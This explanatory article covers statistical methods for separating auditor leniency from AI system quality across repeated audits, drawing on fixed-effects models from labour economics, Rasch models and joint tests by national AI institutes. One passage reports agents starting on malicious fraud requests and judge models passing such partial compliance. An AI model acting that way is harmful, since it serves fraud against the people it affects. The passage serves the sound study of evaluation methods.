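# Separating Auditor Leniency from AI System Quality in Repeated Evaluations

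## What does an audit result reflect besides the system?

An AI audit assesses an AI system and produces a result other people can use: a score, a grade, or a verdict such as pass or fail. The auditor produces that result, and can be an organisation (such as a government institute or a private firm), a person who reads and marks transcripts, or a language model that works from a prompt and a set of test tools. The system is the model or agent being assessed (an agent is a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks). A version that has changed materially counts as a new system, because its safety may have changed too.

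Many systems go through more than one audit. A developer updates its model, a customer or regulator asks for a new assessment, and readers compare the new result with the old one. Each of these occasions is a round. A panel is a set of results in which auditors and systems appear repeatedly, with each result labelled by auditor, system and round. Readers want to learn about system quality, the property the audit is meant to measure, such as safety or reliability, but the results also reflect the auditors' habits.

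An auditor is lenient if they tend to give better results than other auditors would give the same system, and severe if they tend to give worse ones. Higher scores mean better results here. Leniency is defined only by comparison with other auditors, so the lenient auditor may be the one who is right.

### The stages of an audit

An auditor chooses tests, elicits behaviour from the system, scores that behaviour and reaches a verdict. Two competent auditors can differ at any of these stages.

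An audit result partly reflects which tests the auditor chose. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed how two models fared on two sets of hacking puzzles. The choice of puzzle set affected success rates more than the prompt, the tools or the setting that controls randomness. An auditor who had used only the harder set, Cybench, would have looked more severe than one who had used only the easier set, Intercode.

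Elicitation is the work of getting a system to show what it can or will do. The auditor writes the prompt and decides which tools the system gets, how many attempts it has and how long its answers can be. If the length limit cuts a model off in the middle of its reasoning, the score drops even though the model hasn't changed.

The scorer may be a program that compares answers with a key, a person, or a judge model, which is a language model that reads the record of a test and marks it. The verdict also depends on how the auditor combines the scores. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports one set of 60 runs in which an agent met 80.0% of the individual criteria for doing its tasks correctly, but met all of the criteria in only 38.3% of the runs. Two auditors could therefore agree on every detail of what the agent did and still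 publish different figures.

Government evaluators have begun to standardise some of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links institutes from nine countries and the European Union, finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. The guidance covers the choice of benchmarks (standard sets of test items), elicitation, the settings under which a model runs, and scoring criteria, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). It does not cover the interpretation of results, and it excludes tests of agents altogether, as Australia's Department of Industry (2026) notes in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. Auditors therefore still largely decide for themselves how to reach a verdict.

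Auditors can differ in set-up or in judgment. Set-up differences are in the tests, prompts, tools, limits and scoring code, and auditors can usually trace them by exchanging code and logs. Judgment differences remain when auditors look at the same record of a system's behaviour and disagree about whether it was acceptable. Exchanging code doesn't help with these, so auditors have to mark the same records and compare their marks. Both kinds affect how lenient an auditor appears, because a reader who sees only the final score can't tell which one changed it.

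### A change of auditors between rounds

Suppose auditor A scores a system 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the next round, auditor B joins, and each auditor scores half of the cases.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 70 | 78 |
| Auditor B | no score | 65 |
| Raw mean | 70 | 71.5 |

The system's score rises by 8 points on A's scale, but the raw mean rises by only 1.5, so a reader would conclude that the system had barely changed. The 6.5-point difference arises because B scores 13 points below A and supplies half of the round's results: 8 − (½ × 13) = 1.5.

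The headline figure therefore depends on how the auditors split the work. If B scores a share *s* of the cases, the raw mean in round 2 is 78 − 13*s*. If B scores more than 8/13 of the cases, about 62%, the mean falls below 70 and the system appears to have got worse. If B scores all of them, the system appears to have lost 5 points. The system and both auditors' standards are the same whatever the split.

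Reading the 8 points as improvement assumes that the two halves of the cases were equally hard and that A's standard did not change between rounds. If A's half was easy enough to add 6 points to a score, and B's half was hard enough to subtract 6, then A would have given the full set 72 and B would have given it 71. The true rise on A's scale would be 2 points, and the auditors would hardly differ. Assigning cases at random guards against such a difference in difficulty. If A became 8 points more generous between rounds, the system did not improve at all, and the table would look the same.

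Statisticians generalise the subtraction with a model that has one term for each auditor and one for each system. The model only works if two or more auditors assess the same system version, as A and B did in round 2.

### What happened when institutes tested the same systems

Real evaluators differ by amounts like these. The best evidence from organisations comes from joint tests that national AI safety institutes ran to study testing methods more than the models.

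The first was a pilot in October and November 2024. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, described it in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024). Teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested one open model, Llama-3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, all three teams had the model reason step by step and showed it eight worked examples first. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Singapore's first result was 89.9% correct, compared with 96.4% (± 0.5) for the United States and 94.8% (± 0.6) for the United Kingdom.

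The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the 6.5-point gap between the American and Singaporean institutes to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the code that extracts the final answer from the text. After these were fixed, Singapore's figure was 96.2%. The gap came entirely from set-up, not from any disagreement about what a right answer was, and a reader who saw only the two scores could not have known this.

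The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise an answer for both wrong and missing material.

| Institute | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
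| United Kingdom | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

Debugging could not close the American team's 9.4-point lead over the British team, because there was no bug. The American team had spent extra time refining its prompt, so its score is arguably closer to what the model can do when someone works on the prompt, while the British score is arguably closer to what a casual user gets. Which score describes system quality depends on the purpose of the audit. The pilot also tested only one system, so it can't show whether the American team's lead would carry over to another model.

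*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a second exercise, which compared a judge model with human annotators in ten languages. The third exercise made the same comparison for agents, and it isolates judgment much better than the pilot does. The network published the results on 17 July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). In the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran two agents once through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two judge models and human annotators from the participating institutes then marked the same trajectories (a trajectory is the full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer). Since every marker assessed the same behaviour, any disagreement came from the marking.

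Seah and colleagues compared two judge models with human pass-or-fail labels. One disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. *International joint testing exercise*, UK AISI's summary, gives the averages as about 23% and 28%. Some disagreements were about the task itself. For example, the judge models classified an order to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Others were about the agent's conduct. Some agents started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed them for partial compliance, while some judge models passed them because the harm was incomplete.

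The judge models were mostly more lenient than the humans, though both were stricter for Mandarin Chinese. A disagreement rate does not measure leniency. If a judge model disagrees with the humans on 23 tasks in 100 and passes 20 that they failed, it raises the pass rate by 17 points. If it passes 12 that they failed and fails 11 that they passed, it raises the pass rate by only one point, despite the same number of disagreements.

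The human annotators also sometimes reached different conclusions about the same trajectory, and some forced a pass or a fail where others preferred "not applicable". These differences complicate comparisons across languages, because each institute annotated only one to three languages and the annotators therefore changed along with the language. One agent's pass rate ranged from about 33% in one language to about 57% in another, and the gap could come from the agent or from the annotators. The two judge models marked every language and could in principle serve as a common reference across languages, but the developer of one model claims support for English only.

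The exercise also gives some reason not to exaggerate set-up effects. In its cybersecurity strand the UK, Australian and EU teams started from shared settings and varied one thing at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or taking away a single tool made no significant difference to success rates. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one of the two models and left the other alone. (The full report and the official summary contradict each other about which model it was.)

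In June 2026 Baek and colleagues published the joint test that comes closest to a panel. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea each tested the same three agents on the same 12 office tasks, six from each institute, with ten runs per agent and task. Both institutes used the same scoring criteria and judge model. For a task about scheduling a meeting, one correctness criterion required the invitation to go out for the right date and time, and one safety criterion required emails to the outside company to leave out an internal note about suing it. Each institute built its own testing pipeline, and they deliberately kept the differences. Singapore simulated its tools or ran them locally, while Korea connected some of its tools to live services, and the two set different limits on run length.

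The table gives the share of runs that were fully correct and fully safe.

| Tasks | Agent | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within 5 points of each other, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples of about 60 runs. The exception is agent B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap is 23.3 points. That is about 2.6 standard errors if the runs count as independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although choosing the largest of six gaps makes it look like slightly stronger evidence than it is. Almost all of the gap comes from correctness, as agent B was fully safe in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's.

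The judge model probably did not cause the gap, and the pipelines are a more likely source. People at the institutes checked a 10% sample of the trajectories. On Singapore's tasks, they agreed with the judge model on all 183 criteria from Singapore's runs and on 180 of 183 from Korea's. Across both sets of tasks, agreement was 99.3% for Singapore's runs and 95.6% for Korea's. These rates look far better than those of 2025, partly because they count narrow yes-or-no criteria one by one. Counted by whole trajectory, agreement on Singapore's runs was 91.7%. The check was small, though, and if a shared judge model is too lenient with everyone, both institutes' scores rise together and comparing them does not reveal the leniency.

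Even the order of the agents differed between the two institutes. On Korea's tasks, Singapore's runs put B first for the share of correctness criteria met (93.5%), then C (89.7%) and A (86.4%). Korea's runs put A first (90.2%), then B (84.5%) and C (74.2%). Part of the difference arose because Singapore excluded 17 runs that hit its limit, eight of them C's. If it had counted those runs as meeting no criteria, B would have scored 86.5%, A 81.3% and C 79.0%, moving C from second to last. The institutes agreed on which agent did best on safety, with B meeting the largest share of the safety criteria on both sets of tasks in both pipelines.

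### Level, change and rank

A reader of audit results may want to know how good a system is, how it has changed over time, or how it ranks against other systems. Auditors affect each of these differently.

The level is how safe or reliable the system is in absolute terms. Someone deciding whether to deploy the system needs to know the level, but it is also the hardest thing to estimate. In the worked example, auditor A's average is 78 and auditor B's is 65. If their cases were equally hard, at least one of them is wrong about the level. Comparing the auditors shows how far apart they are, but finding out which is closer to the truth requires an outside check.

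A change in quality is easier to establish than its level. If A is 10 points too generous in both rounds, subtracting one score from the other removes the error, and the 8-point rise stands. The reader needs to know only that A's leniency has stayed the same, not whether A is lenient.

Leniency does not affect rank when one auditor assesses all the systems and is equally lenient with each. It can affect rank when different auditors assess different systems, because a system can then rank first by being assigned a more lenient auditor. Having every auditor assess every system removes that advantage, but the auditors may still rank the systems differently. Singapore and Korea tested the same three agents on the same tasks, yet ranked different agents first for correctness on Korea's six tasks.

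## How does a panel of audits separate the auditor from the system?

In the earlier example, auditors A and B both scored the updated system, and subtracting one score from the other put B 13 points below A. A panel with ten auditors and thirty system versions needs a more systematic method, because many pairs of auditors will have no version in common. The usual method treats every result as a sum of three parts:

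result = quality of the system version + leniency of the auditor + noise

Quality is one number for each version of the system, and it is the same whoever carries out the audit. A new version's quality may be higher or lower than the old one's by any amount. Leniency is one number for each auditor, the amount by which that auditor raises any result, so a severe auditor has a negative leniency. Noise is everything else that affects a particular result, such as an easy draw of test cases, randomness in the system's output or a marking error, and it averages out to zero over many audits. Running more test cases reduces noise but doesn't change leniency.

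Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, use this equation for human reviewers who score recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. They treat each batch of recordings, roughly one a fortnight, as a system version, since the agent may change between batches. They also show that when the reviewers change, the raw average moves by the change in quality plus a term for each reviewer, which is the change in that reviewer's share of the work multiplied by the reviewer's leniency. In the earlier example, B's term accounts for the 6.5 points that the raw mean lost.

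### Why one auditor has to serve as the reference

If every version were 5 points better than a reader believes and every auditor 5 points more severe, every result would be the same. Audit results alone therefore can't distinguish good systems with strict auditors from mediocre systems with generous ones. Jochmans and Weidner (2016) point out in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* that adding any constant to one set of effects and subtracting it from the other leaves the results unchanged.

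Statisticians call a quantity identified if the data and the stated assumptions determine it. Differences in leniency between auditors can be identified, but the absolute level of leniency cannot, even with more results of the same kind.

The solution is to choose one auditor as the reference and set that auditor's leniency to zero. Every other auditor's leniency is then measured in points above or below the reference, and a version's quality is the result the reference auditor would be expected to give it. Choosing A as the reference is only a convention and doesn't make A right. Zhang and Esposito accept that they can't say which of their reviewers is right about the agent. If B becomes the reference in the earlier example, the old system's quality falls from 70 to 57 and the updated system's from 78 to 65, but the improvement is still 8 points.

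Analysts can also set the average leniency to zero, as economists often do with the equivalent number for firms. But in audits, the average changes whenever an auditor joins or leaves, which would shift the quality figure for every version even if the systems and the remaining auditors have not changed. An auditor with a long record is a steadier reference.

### Two subtractions and a chain

The method is based on two subtractions. When two auditors assess the same version, subtracting one result from the other cancels the version's quality and leaves the difference in the auditors' leniency, plus some noise. Subtracting one auditor's results for two versions cancels that auditor's leniency and leaves the difference in quality, again with some noise.

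Combining the two subtractions lets us compare two versions even if no auditor has assessed both. For example, if auditor A assesses versions X and Y, and auditor B assesses Y and Z, we can compare X with Z through Y.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 80 | 70 | no score |
| Auditor B | no score | 60 | 66 |

A reader who compares the published scores of X and Z sees a gap of 14 points. But B gave Y 10 points less than A did, so A would probably have given Z about 76. The adjusted gap between X and Z is 4 points. In one line:

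(80 − 70) + (60 − 66) = 4

The first bracket compares X with Y on A's scale, and the second compares Y with Z on B's scale. Each auditor's leniency is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

Comparing the auditors' averages would have overstated the leniency gap. A's scores average 75 and B's average 63, a difference of 12 points, but A is only 10 points more lenient. The other 2 points arise because A assessed a slightly better pair of versions. An auditor with a high average may be lenient or may have assessed good systems.

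The adjustment makes the estimate noisier because the adjusted gap combines four results, each with its own noise. If the noise is independent across results and always has variance σ², the adjusted gap has a variance of 4σ². If A had assessed both X and Z, a direct comparison would have combined only two results, with a variance of 2σ². The standard error of the adjusted gap is therefore about 41% larger than that of a direct comparison. Each further auditor in a chain adds another 2σ² to the variance.

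The raw gap of 14 points also combines only two results, so it is as precise as a direct comparison, but it includes the difference between the auditors. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the raw gap has a standard error of 4.2, and the adjusted gap of 4 points has a standard error of 6. A reader of the raw scores would be fairly confident that X is better than Z, even though the adjusted gap is too uncertain to show which is better.

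### More results than unknowns

The chain has four results and four unknowns: the quality of three versions and the leniency of B relative to A. The model therefore fits any set of scores perfectly, so the fit is not evidence that the model is right.

That changes if A also assesses Z and gives it 74, adding a fifth result. X now leads Z by 6 points on A's scale, while the chain still gives a lead of 4. B's score is 10 points below A's on Y and 8 points below on Z. Analysts usually reconcile these differences by least squares, which chooses the qualities and leniencies that minimize the sum of the squared leftovers. Here it sets B's leniency at −9 and the gap between X and Z at 5.5 points. The variance of that gap is 1.75σ², a little less than that of the direct comparison alone, because the chain adds some information.

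The extra result also allows a first check of the model, since B should be equally far below A on both versions. The two gaps differ by 2 points. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 in each result would give that difference a standard deviation of 6, so 2 points is consistent with noise. A difference of 20 points would suggest that one number can't describe B's leniency.

Large panels need a computer, but the calculation can be simple. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026), written for economists, describes a "zigzag" procedure that alternates between estimating two sets of unknowns, which here are system quality and auditor leniency. For the four results in the chain, it starts by assuming that neither auditor is lenient. X then has a quality of 80, Y has 65 (the mean of 70 and 60) and Z has 66. Compared with those figures, A's scores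 are 2.5 points too high on average and B's are 2.5 points too low. Correcting for this gives X 77.5, Y 65 and Z 68.5, which cuts the gap between X and Z from 14 points to 9. The next two passes reduce the gap to 6.5 and then 5.25. Each pass halves the remaining part of the gap that comes from the auditors, and the estimate settles at 4.

### Where the method comes from

Labour economists developed this method to study pay. A firm that pays more than others on average may pay everyone more than other firms would, or it may employ people who would be well paid anywhere. Average pay can't distinguish these explanations, just as the average score an auditor gives can't distinguish a generous auditor from good systems.

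In *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999) addressed the problem using records of over one million French workers and more than 500,000 firms. They modelled the logarithm of a worker's annual pay as the sum of a person effect, a firm effect, measured characteristics that change over time, and a residual. Because they used logarithms, a firm effect is a percentage premium that the firm pays all its workers.

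Workers who change jobs make it possible to separate the effect of the person on pay from the effect of the firm. When a worker moves, the person effect stays the same and the firm effect changes, so the change in pay estimates the difference between the two firms' effects. In an audit panel, the system version corresponds to the worker and the auditor to the firm.

| Study of pay | Panel of audits |
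|---|---|
| Worker | System version |
| Firm | Auditor |
| Pay premium of the firm | Leniency of the auditor |
| Worker who has jobs at two firms | Version that two auditors assess |
| Worker who stays at one firm | Version that only one auditor assesses |

Not every worker has to change employers for this method to work. In the French data, 59.4% of workers had only one employer, but about four-fifths of them worked at a firm that had at some point employed someone who moved. Once economists have estimated a firm's premium from the movers, they can subtract it from the pay of everyone else there. Similarly, only B assessed version Z in the chain, but B's score for Y lets a reader put Z on A's scale.

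After this adjustment, the 1999 analysis attributed about 90% of pay differences between industries, and about 75% of the extra pay at large firms, to the people who worked there. These figures are uncertain because the analysis relied on approximations, as computers of the time could not solve the full least-squares problem. Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz (2002) later computed the exact solution in *Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data*. For France, the exact firm effects had a correlation of only 0.184 with the approximate ones, but people still mattered more than firms.

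The same structure appears with students and teachers, patients and doctors, and judges and districts (Kline, 2025, *Branching Fixed Effects*). Economists have asked whether some regions use more health care because of their doctors and hospitals or because of their patients. They followed patients who moved between regions, and Bonhomme and colleagues report that both explanations matter.

Audits have an advantage over job moves because two auditors can assess the same version in the same week. A worker leaves one firm before joining the next, so the wages come from different periods, and other things may have changed in between. A panel of audits is closer to bank lending, which Bonhomme and colleagues also discuss. A company can borrow from several banks at once, so economists can estimate a separate effect for each bank in each period. Similarly, when auditors share a version in every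 round, researchers can estimate the gap in their leniency separately for each round.

### Which comparisons a panel supports

To compare two auditors, a reader needs a chain of shared versions that leads from one to the other. A panel is connected if such a chain links every pair of auditors. If it is not connected, it splits into separate groups, and Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz give a simple procedure for finding them. For audits, it would run as follows:

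1. Start a group with any auditor.
2. Add every version that the auditors in the group have assessed.
3. Add every auditor who has assessed any version in the group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to add, then start a new group with any auditor who remains.

Within a group, the data identify every difference in leniency and every difference in quality. Between groups they identify none, and each group needs its own reference auditor. The total number of quantities that a panel identifies is:

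versions + auditors − separate groups

Building up a group one piece at a time shows why. The group starts with one auditor and one version that the auditor has assessed. With that auditor as the reference, the result gives the version's quality. If the same auditor assessed a second version, its quality follows by subtraction. If a second auditor assessed either version, that auditor's leniency follows too. Each new auditor or version adds one unknown and at least one result that determines it. Only the reference auditor's leniency can't be determined from the group's results, so the panel is left with one undetermined unknown per group.

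Three ways for two auditors to cover versions X, Y and Z show how the count works.

| Design | Results | Groups | Quantities identified | Comparison of X with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both assess all three | 6 | 1 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | Possible, with two results to spare |
| A assesses X and Y, B assesses Y and Z | 4 | 1 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | Possible, with none to spare |
| A assesses X and Y, B assesses only Z | 3 | 2 | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 | Impossible |

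The last two designs differ only in B's assessment of Y. An organisation that cut this audit as wasteful, because A had already assessed Y, could no longer compare X and Z.

Even very large data sets can split into unconnected groups. The French pay records covered 1,166,305 workers and 521,180 firms, which formed 141,552 groups. The largest group held 974,985 of the workers but only 334,637 of the firms, leaving out more than a third of the firms. Economists usually keep the largest group and drop the rest, which mostly removes small firms. Doing the same with a panel of audits would probably remove new auditors and those with few clients, whose standards readers know least about.

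A connected panel can also depend on just one link. Kline notes that many firms in a widely used Italian data set are linked by a single worker's move. If two groups of auditors share only one version, an error in one of that version's results shifts every comparison between the groups by the same amount.

### When each version has only one auditor

Suppose three developers each hire a different auditor for their latest release. The panel has three versions, three auditors and three unconnected groups, so it identifies only three quantities, which are the published results themselves. If auditor A gives version X 80 and auditor B gives version Z 66, the versions may be equally good and A 14 points more lenient than B, or the auditors may be equally lenient and X 14 points better than Z. Z could even be 6 points better than X, if A is 20 points more lenient than B. Ten thousand more test runs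 would make both scores more precise but would not show which of these explanations is true.

If auditor A assesses ten versions and auditor B assesses ten others, we can estimate the differences within each set, but we can't rank all twenty versions together.

The problem is easier to miss when a developer changes auditor at the same time as it releases a new version. Suppose auditor A assesses version 1 in three rounds and gives it 70, 71 and 69. The developer then releases version 2 and hires auditor B, who gives it 63, 62 and 64. Each auditor's scores are consistent, and the average drops by 7 points when both the version and the auditor change. The first three scores estimate the quality of version 1 plus A's leniency, and the last three estimate the quality of version 2 plus B's leniency. The difference between them is therefore the change in quality plus the gap in leniency, and more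 rounds of the same kind would only measure this total more precisely.

One more audit would resolve it. If A assessed version 2 and gave it 76, version 2 would be about 6 points better than version 1, B would be about 13 points more severe than A, and the apparent decline would have been an improvement. B could instead assess version 1, if the developer has kept it available. The model's name is not enough to establish this because a vendor can update what it serves under the same name, as Zhang and Esposito note. It is therefore safer to have the outgoing and incoming auditors both assess the same version before the handover.

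Random assignment is a possible substitute for overlap. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Leniency Designs*, discuss studies of decision-makers such as patent examiners, who each handle different applications. If a coin flip decides which of two examiners handles an application, both receive equally strong applications on average. The difference between their approval rates then estimates the difference in leniency, even though they never examine the same application. (These studies mainly use leniency to measure the effects of the decisions, for example whether receiving a patent makes a firm more inventive. An audit panel estimates leniency in order to remove it.)

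Randomly assigning systems to auditors works well when there are many systems. Suppose systems vary in quality with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each auditor receives 50 of them at random, the difference between the auditors' averages estimates the leniency gap with a standard error of about 2 points, before counting noise. If each auditor receives only one, the standard error is about 14 points. Audits of the most capable AI models are much closer to the second case because there are few such models.

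Randomisation is more useful within a version. Two auditors who share a version don't have to mark the same test cases, as long as the cases are assigned at random. Marking the same cases gives a more precise comparison, because the difficulty of the cases then cancels exactly.

### What the method assumes

The subtractions give the right answer only under certain assumptions about auditors and about how they come to assess particular systems.

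The stable-auditor assumption is that each auditor's leniency is the same in every round. If A's standard may have changed between the two rounds of the first example, A has to be counted as a different auditor in each round. The panel then has two versions, three auditors and two groups. The old system is in one group and the updated system is in the other, so the 8-point improvement is no longer identified. All comparisons over time in this example therefore depend on the assumption, unless A assesses an unchanged version in both rounds.

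Additivity is the assumption that an auditor's leniency shifts every system's result by the same amount. Under this assumption, the 10-point gap on Y also applies to Z, which A never assessed. The joint test by Singapore and South Korea is a reason for caution, because on Singapore's tasks the gap between the two institutes was much wider for one agent than for the other two. Evidence from studies of pay is mixed. Bonhomme and colleagues cite Swedish research in which an additive model described wages reasonably well overall, but also studies in which the same firms paid different premiums to men and women, and to different racial groups.

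The method also assumes that the assignment of auditors to systems is unrelated to the noise, though the assignment need not be random. Developers with weak systems may seek out lenient auditors, and the model will still separate leniency from quality if the panel is connected, because it makes no assumption about which systems go to which auditors. The assumption fails if a developer replaces an auditor after an unluckily low score and keeps one after a luckily high score, because the noise in the remaining results no longer averages out to zero. The equivalent in the study of pay is a worker who leaves a firm because of a bad year. In 1999, Abowd and colleagues called job moves of this kind "clearly an important problem" and assumed them away. The assumption must also hold within a version, because B will look severe if B gets the harder cases.

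A less obvious assumption is that a result doesn't depend on earlier audits. Bonhomme and colleagues point out that the pay model rules out any lasting effect of a worker's previous employer, since only the present employer affects the wage. But an auditor may well have read the last audit report. Suppose that B would have given Y 54 but saw A's score of 70 and settled on 60. The gap between the auditors then looks like 10 points, when B's own standard is 16 points below A's. If Z has no earlier report, B scores it by that standard, and the chain understates Z by 6 points. Z should be at 82 on A's scale, which is better than X. Auditors who share a version should therefore score it before they see each other's results.

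## What changes when results are grades or pass-or-fail verdicts?

Adding a constant for leniency works for scores that have room to move up and down, but pass rates and grades have limits. If one auditor passes 95% of a system's cases, no other auditor can pass 10 points more. An auditor who applies the same lower standard everywhere will therefore raise a middling system's pass rate by many points and an excellent system's by very few.

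### Leniency in log-odds

Analysts avoid the limits by working with the logarithm of the odds. The odds of a pass are the probability of a pass divided by the probability of a fail, so a pass rate of 50% means odds of 1 and a pass rate of 95% means odds of 19. The natural logarithm of the odds has no upper or lower limit and is measured in logits. Adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72, whatever they were before.

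| Pass rate from the stricter auditor | Pass rate from an auditor one logit more lenient | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

The difference in leniency is the same in every row, but a reader who saw only the gaps might think the second auditor was especially lenient toward mid-quality systems.

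This doesn't explain why, in the joint test by Singapore and South Korea, the two institutes were much further apart on agent B than on the other two agents. On Singapore's tasks, the gap was 0.95 logits for agent B, 0.13 for agent A and 0.18 in the opposite direction for agent C. If Singapore's pipeline had been 0.95 logits more lenient with every agent, agent A would have scored about 31% there instead of 16.7%.

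### Ceilings and floors can look like bias

Researchers often use a difference-in-differences design to look for bias in a judge model. They might take the gap between the judge and human reviewers on a system from the judge's own developer, and subtract the same gap on a rival's system. This design can give misleading results on a bounded scale. Suppose the judge is one logit more lenient than the humans with every system. The humans pass 50% of the cases from the developer's own system and 95% of the rival's, so the judge passes 73% and 98%. The gaps are 23 points and 3 points, and the judge appears to favour its own developer by 20 points. If the two systems swapped pass rates, the judge would appear to favour the rival by the same amount.

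A floor had a similar effect in *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far language models encourage users to treat them as companions, where lower scores are better. Two judge models scored the same responses, and each test compared treatment responses with control responses. Judge B rarely gave a zero, so it gave the control responses an average of 1.207, compared with judge A's 0.289. That left less room for the treatment to raise judge B's scores. In eight tests of one hypothesis, the effect was significant in six with judge A's scores and in four with judge B's. In a finer set of 24 comparisons, the effect was negative once with judge A and eight times with judge B. The two judges still ranked the systems almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so the ranking is much safer to quote than the size of any effect.

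Suspicious patterns in scores can have causes other than the limits of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how an earlier score affects the score a language-model judge gives, and found downward shifts on a scale with a maximum of 5. If the ceiling had caused these shifts, they should have disappeared among answers that started well below it. But in 60 combinations of model and task with starting averages from 3.0 to 4.5, scores still fell by an average of 0.227 points (interval 0.098 to 0.343). Most audits could use the same simple check by repeating an analysis away from both ends of the scale.

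Another remedy is the Tobit model, which treats a score at the maximum as "at least this high". *The As-If Machine* (2026) used it in a study of how AI-generated scenarios change people's attitudes to policy risks. In one experiment, the scenarios raised the share of people at the top of the scale by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates of the effect were larger than the ordinary estimates. But Tobit estimates depend on an assumed shape for the part of the distribution that the scale cuts off, so they become fragile when most scores are at the maximum.

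When an auditor's pass rate is exactly 100%, the log-odds are infinite and no adjustment helps. Two auditors who both pass every case may have very different standards, and telling them apart requires harder cases that the stricter one might fail.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Examiners who mark essays also differ in severity and also use short scales. In 1989 John Linacre published a model for them, the many-facet Rasch model, which extends Georg Rasch's earlier model of test answers. A facet is anything that systematically affects the grade, such as the piece of work, the criterion or the marker. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write the model for AI outputs like this:

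log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pₙᵢⱼₖ | Probability that auditor *j* gives output *n* grade *k* on criterion *i* |
| Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎ | Probability that the same auditor gives it the next grade down |
| θₙ | Quality of output *n* |
| δᵢ | Difficulty of criterion *i*, which is higher if good grades are harder to get |
| ρⱼ | Severity of auditor *j* |
| τⱼₖ | Threshold between grades *k* − 1 and *k* for auditor *j* |

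Severity has a minus sign, so leniency is λⱼ = −ρⱼ, and the right-hand side becomes θₙ + λⱼ − δᵢ − τⱼₖ. This is the same additive model in logits, with extra terms for the criterion and the grade. Pass-or-fail verdicts have only one threshold, which analysts can include in the criterion's difficulty. An output here is a single answer or run, and a system's quality is the average θ over its outputs.

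Suppose the grades are 1 (poor), 2 (fair) and 3 (good), with thresholds at −1 and +1 logits. The table shows how two auditors, one of whom is one logit more lenient than the other, would grade a middling output (θ − δ = 0.5) and a strong one (θ − δ = 3).

| Output | Auditor | Poor | Fair | Good | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | Reference | 12% | 55% | 33% | 2.21 |
| Middling | Lenient | 3% | 37% | 60% | 2.57 |
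| Strong | Reference | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 2.88 |
| Strong | Lenient | 0.03% | 5% | 95% | 2.95 |

The lenient auditor adds more than a third of a grade to the middling output and less than a tenth to the strong one.

Like the additive model, this model requires analysts to choose a zero, but they must choose one for each extra facet. *DRIVE-T* (2025) used this model to choose questions for a chart-reading test, and set the average rater severity and the average task difficulty to zero.

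### Grades that auditors do not use as intended

Thresholds show how auditors use the scale. In the example, "fair" is the most likely grade for outputs between −1 and +1 logits. An auditor whose thresholds are at −3 and +3 gives "fair" to nearly everything, which psychometricians call centrality. Such an auditor is neither lenient nor severe overall, but raises the grades of weak systems and lowers those of strong ones.

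Thresholds should rise with the grade. When two of them are in the wrong order, one grade is never the most likely, however good or bad the work. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) found that "slightly disagree" was never the most likely answer for 18 of 20 questions on a seven-point scale. The usual fix is to merge such a grade with a neighbouring one.

Another difficulty is that some judge models use only part of the scale, so a five-grade scale may have only two or three grades in practice. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that a judge that never gives a 1 or a 2 provides no data on where its lowest thresholds lie. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judge models' scores bunch near the top of the scale and often tie.

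### Fit statistics and disconnected subsets

Fit statistics compare each result with the model's prediction. Analysts square the difference and divide it by the variance the model predicts. The unweighted average of these values is the outfit statistic, which should be close to 1.

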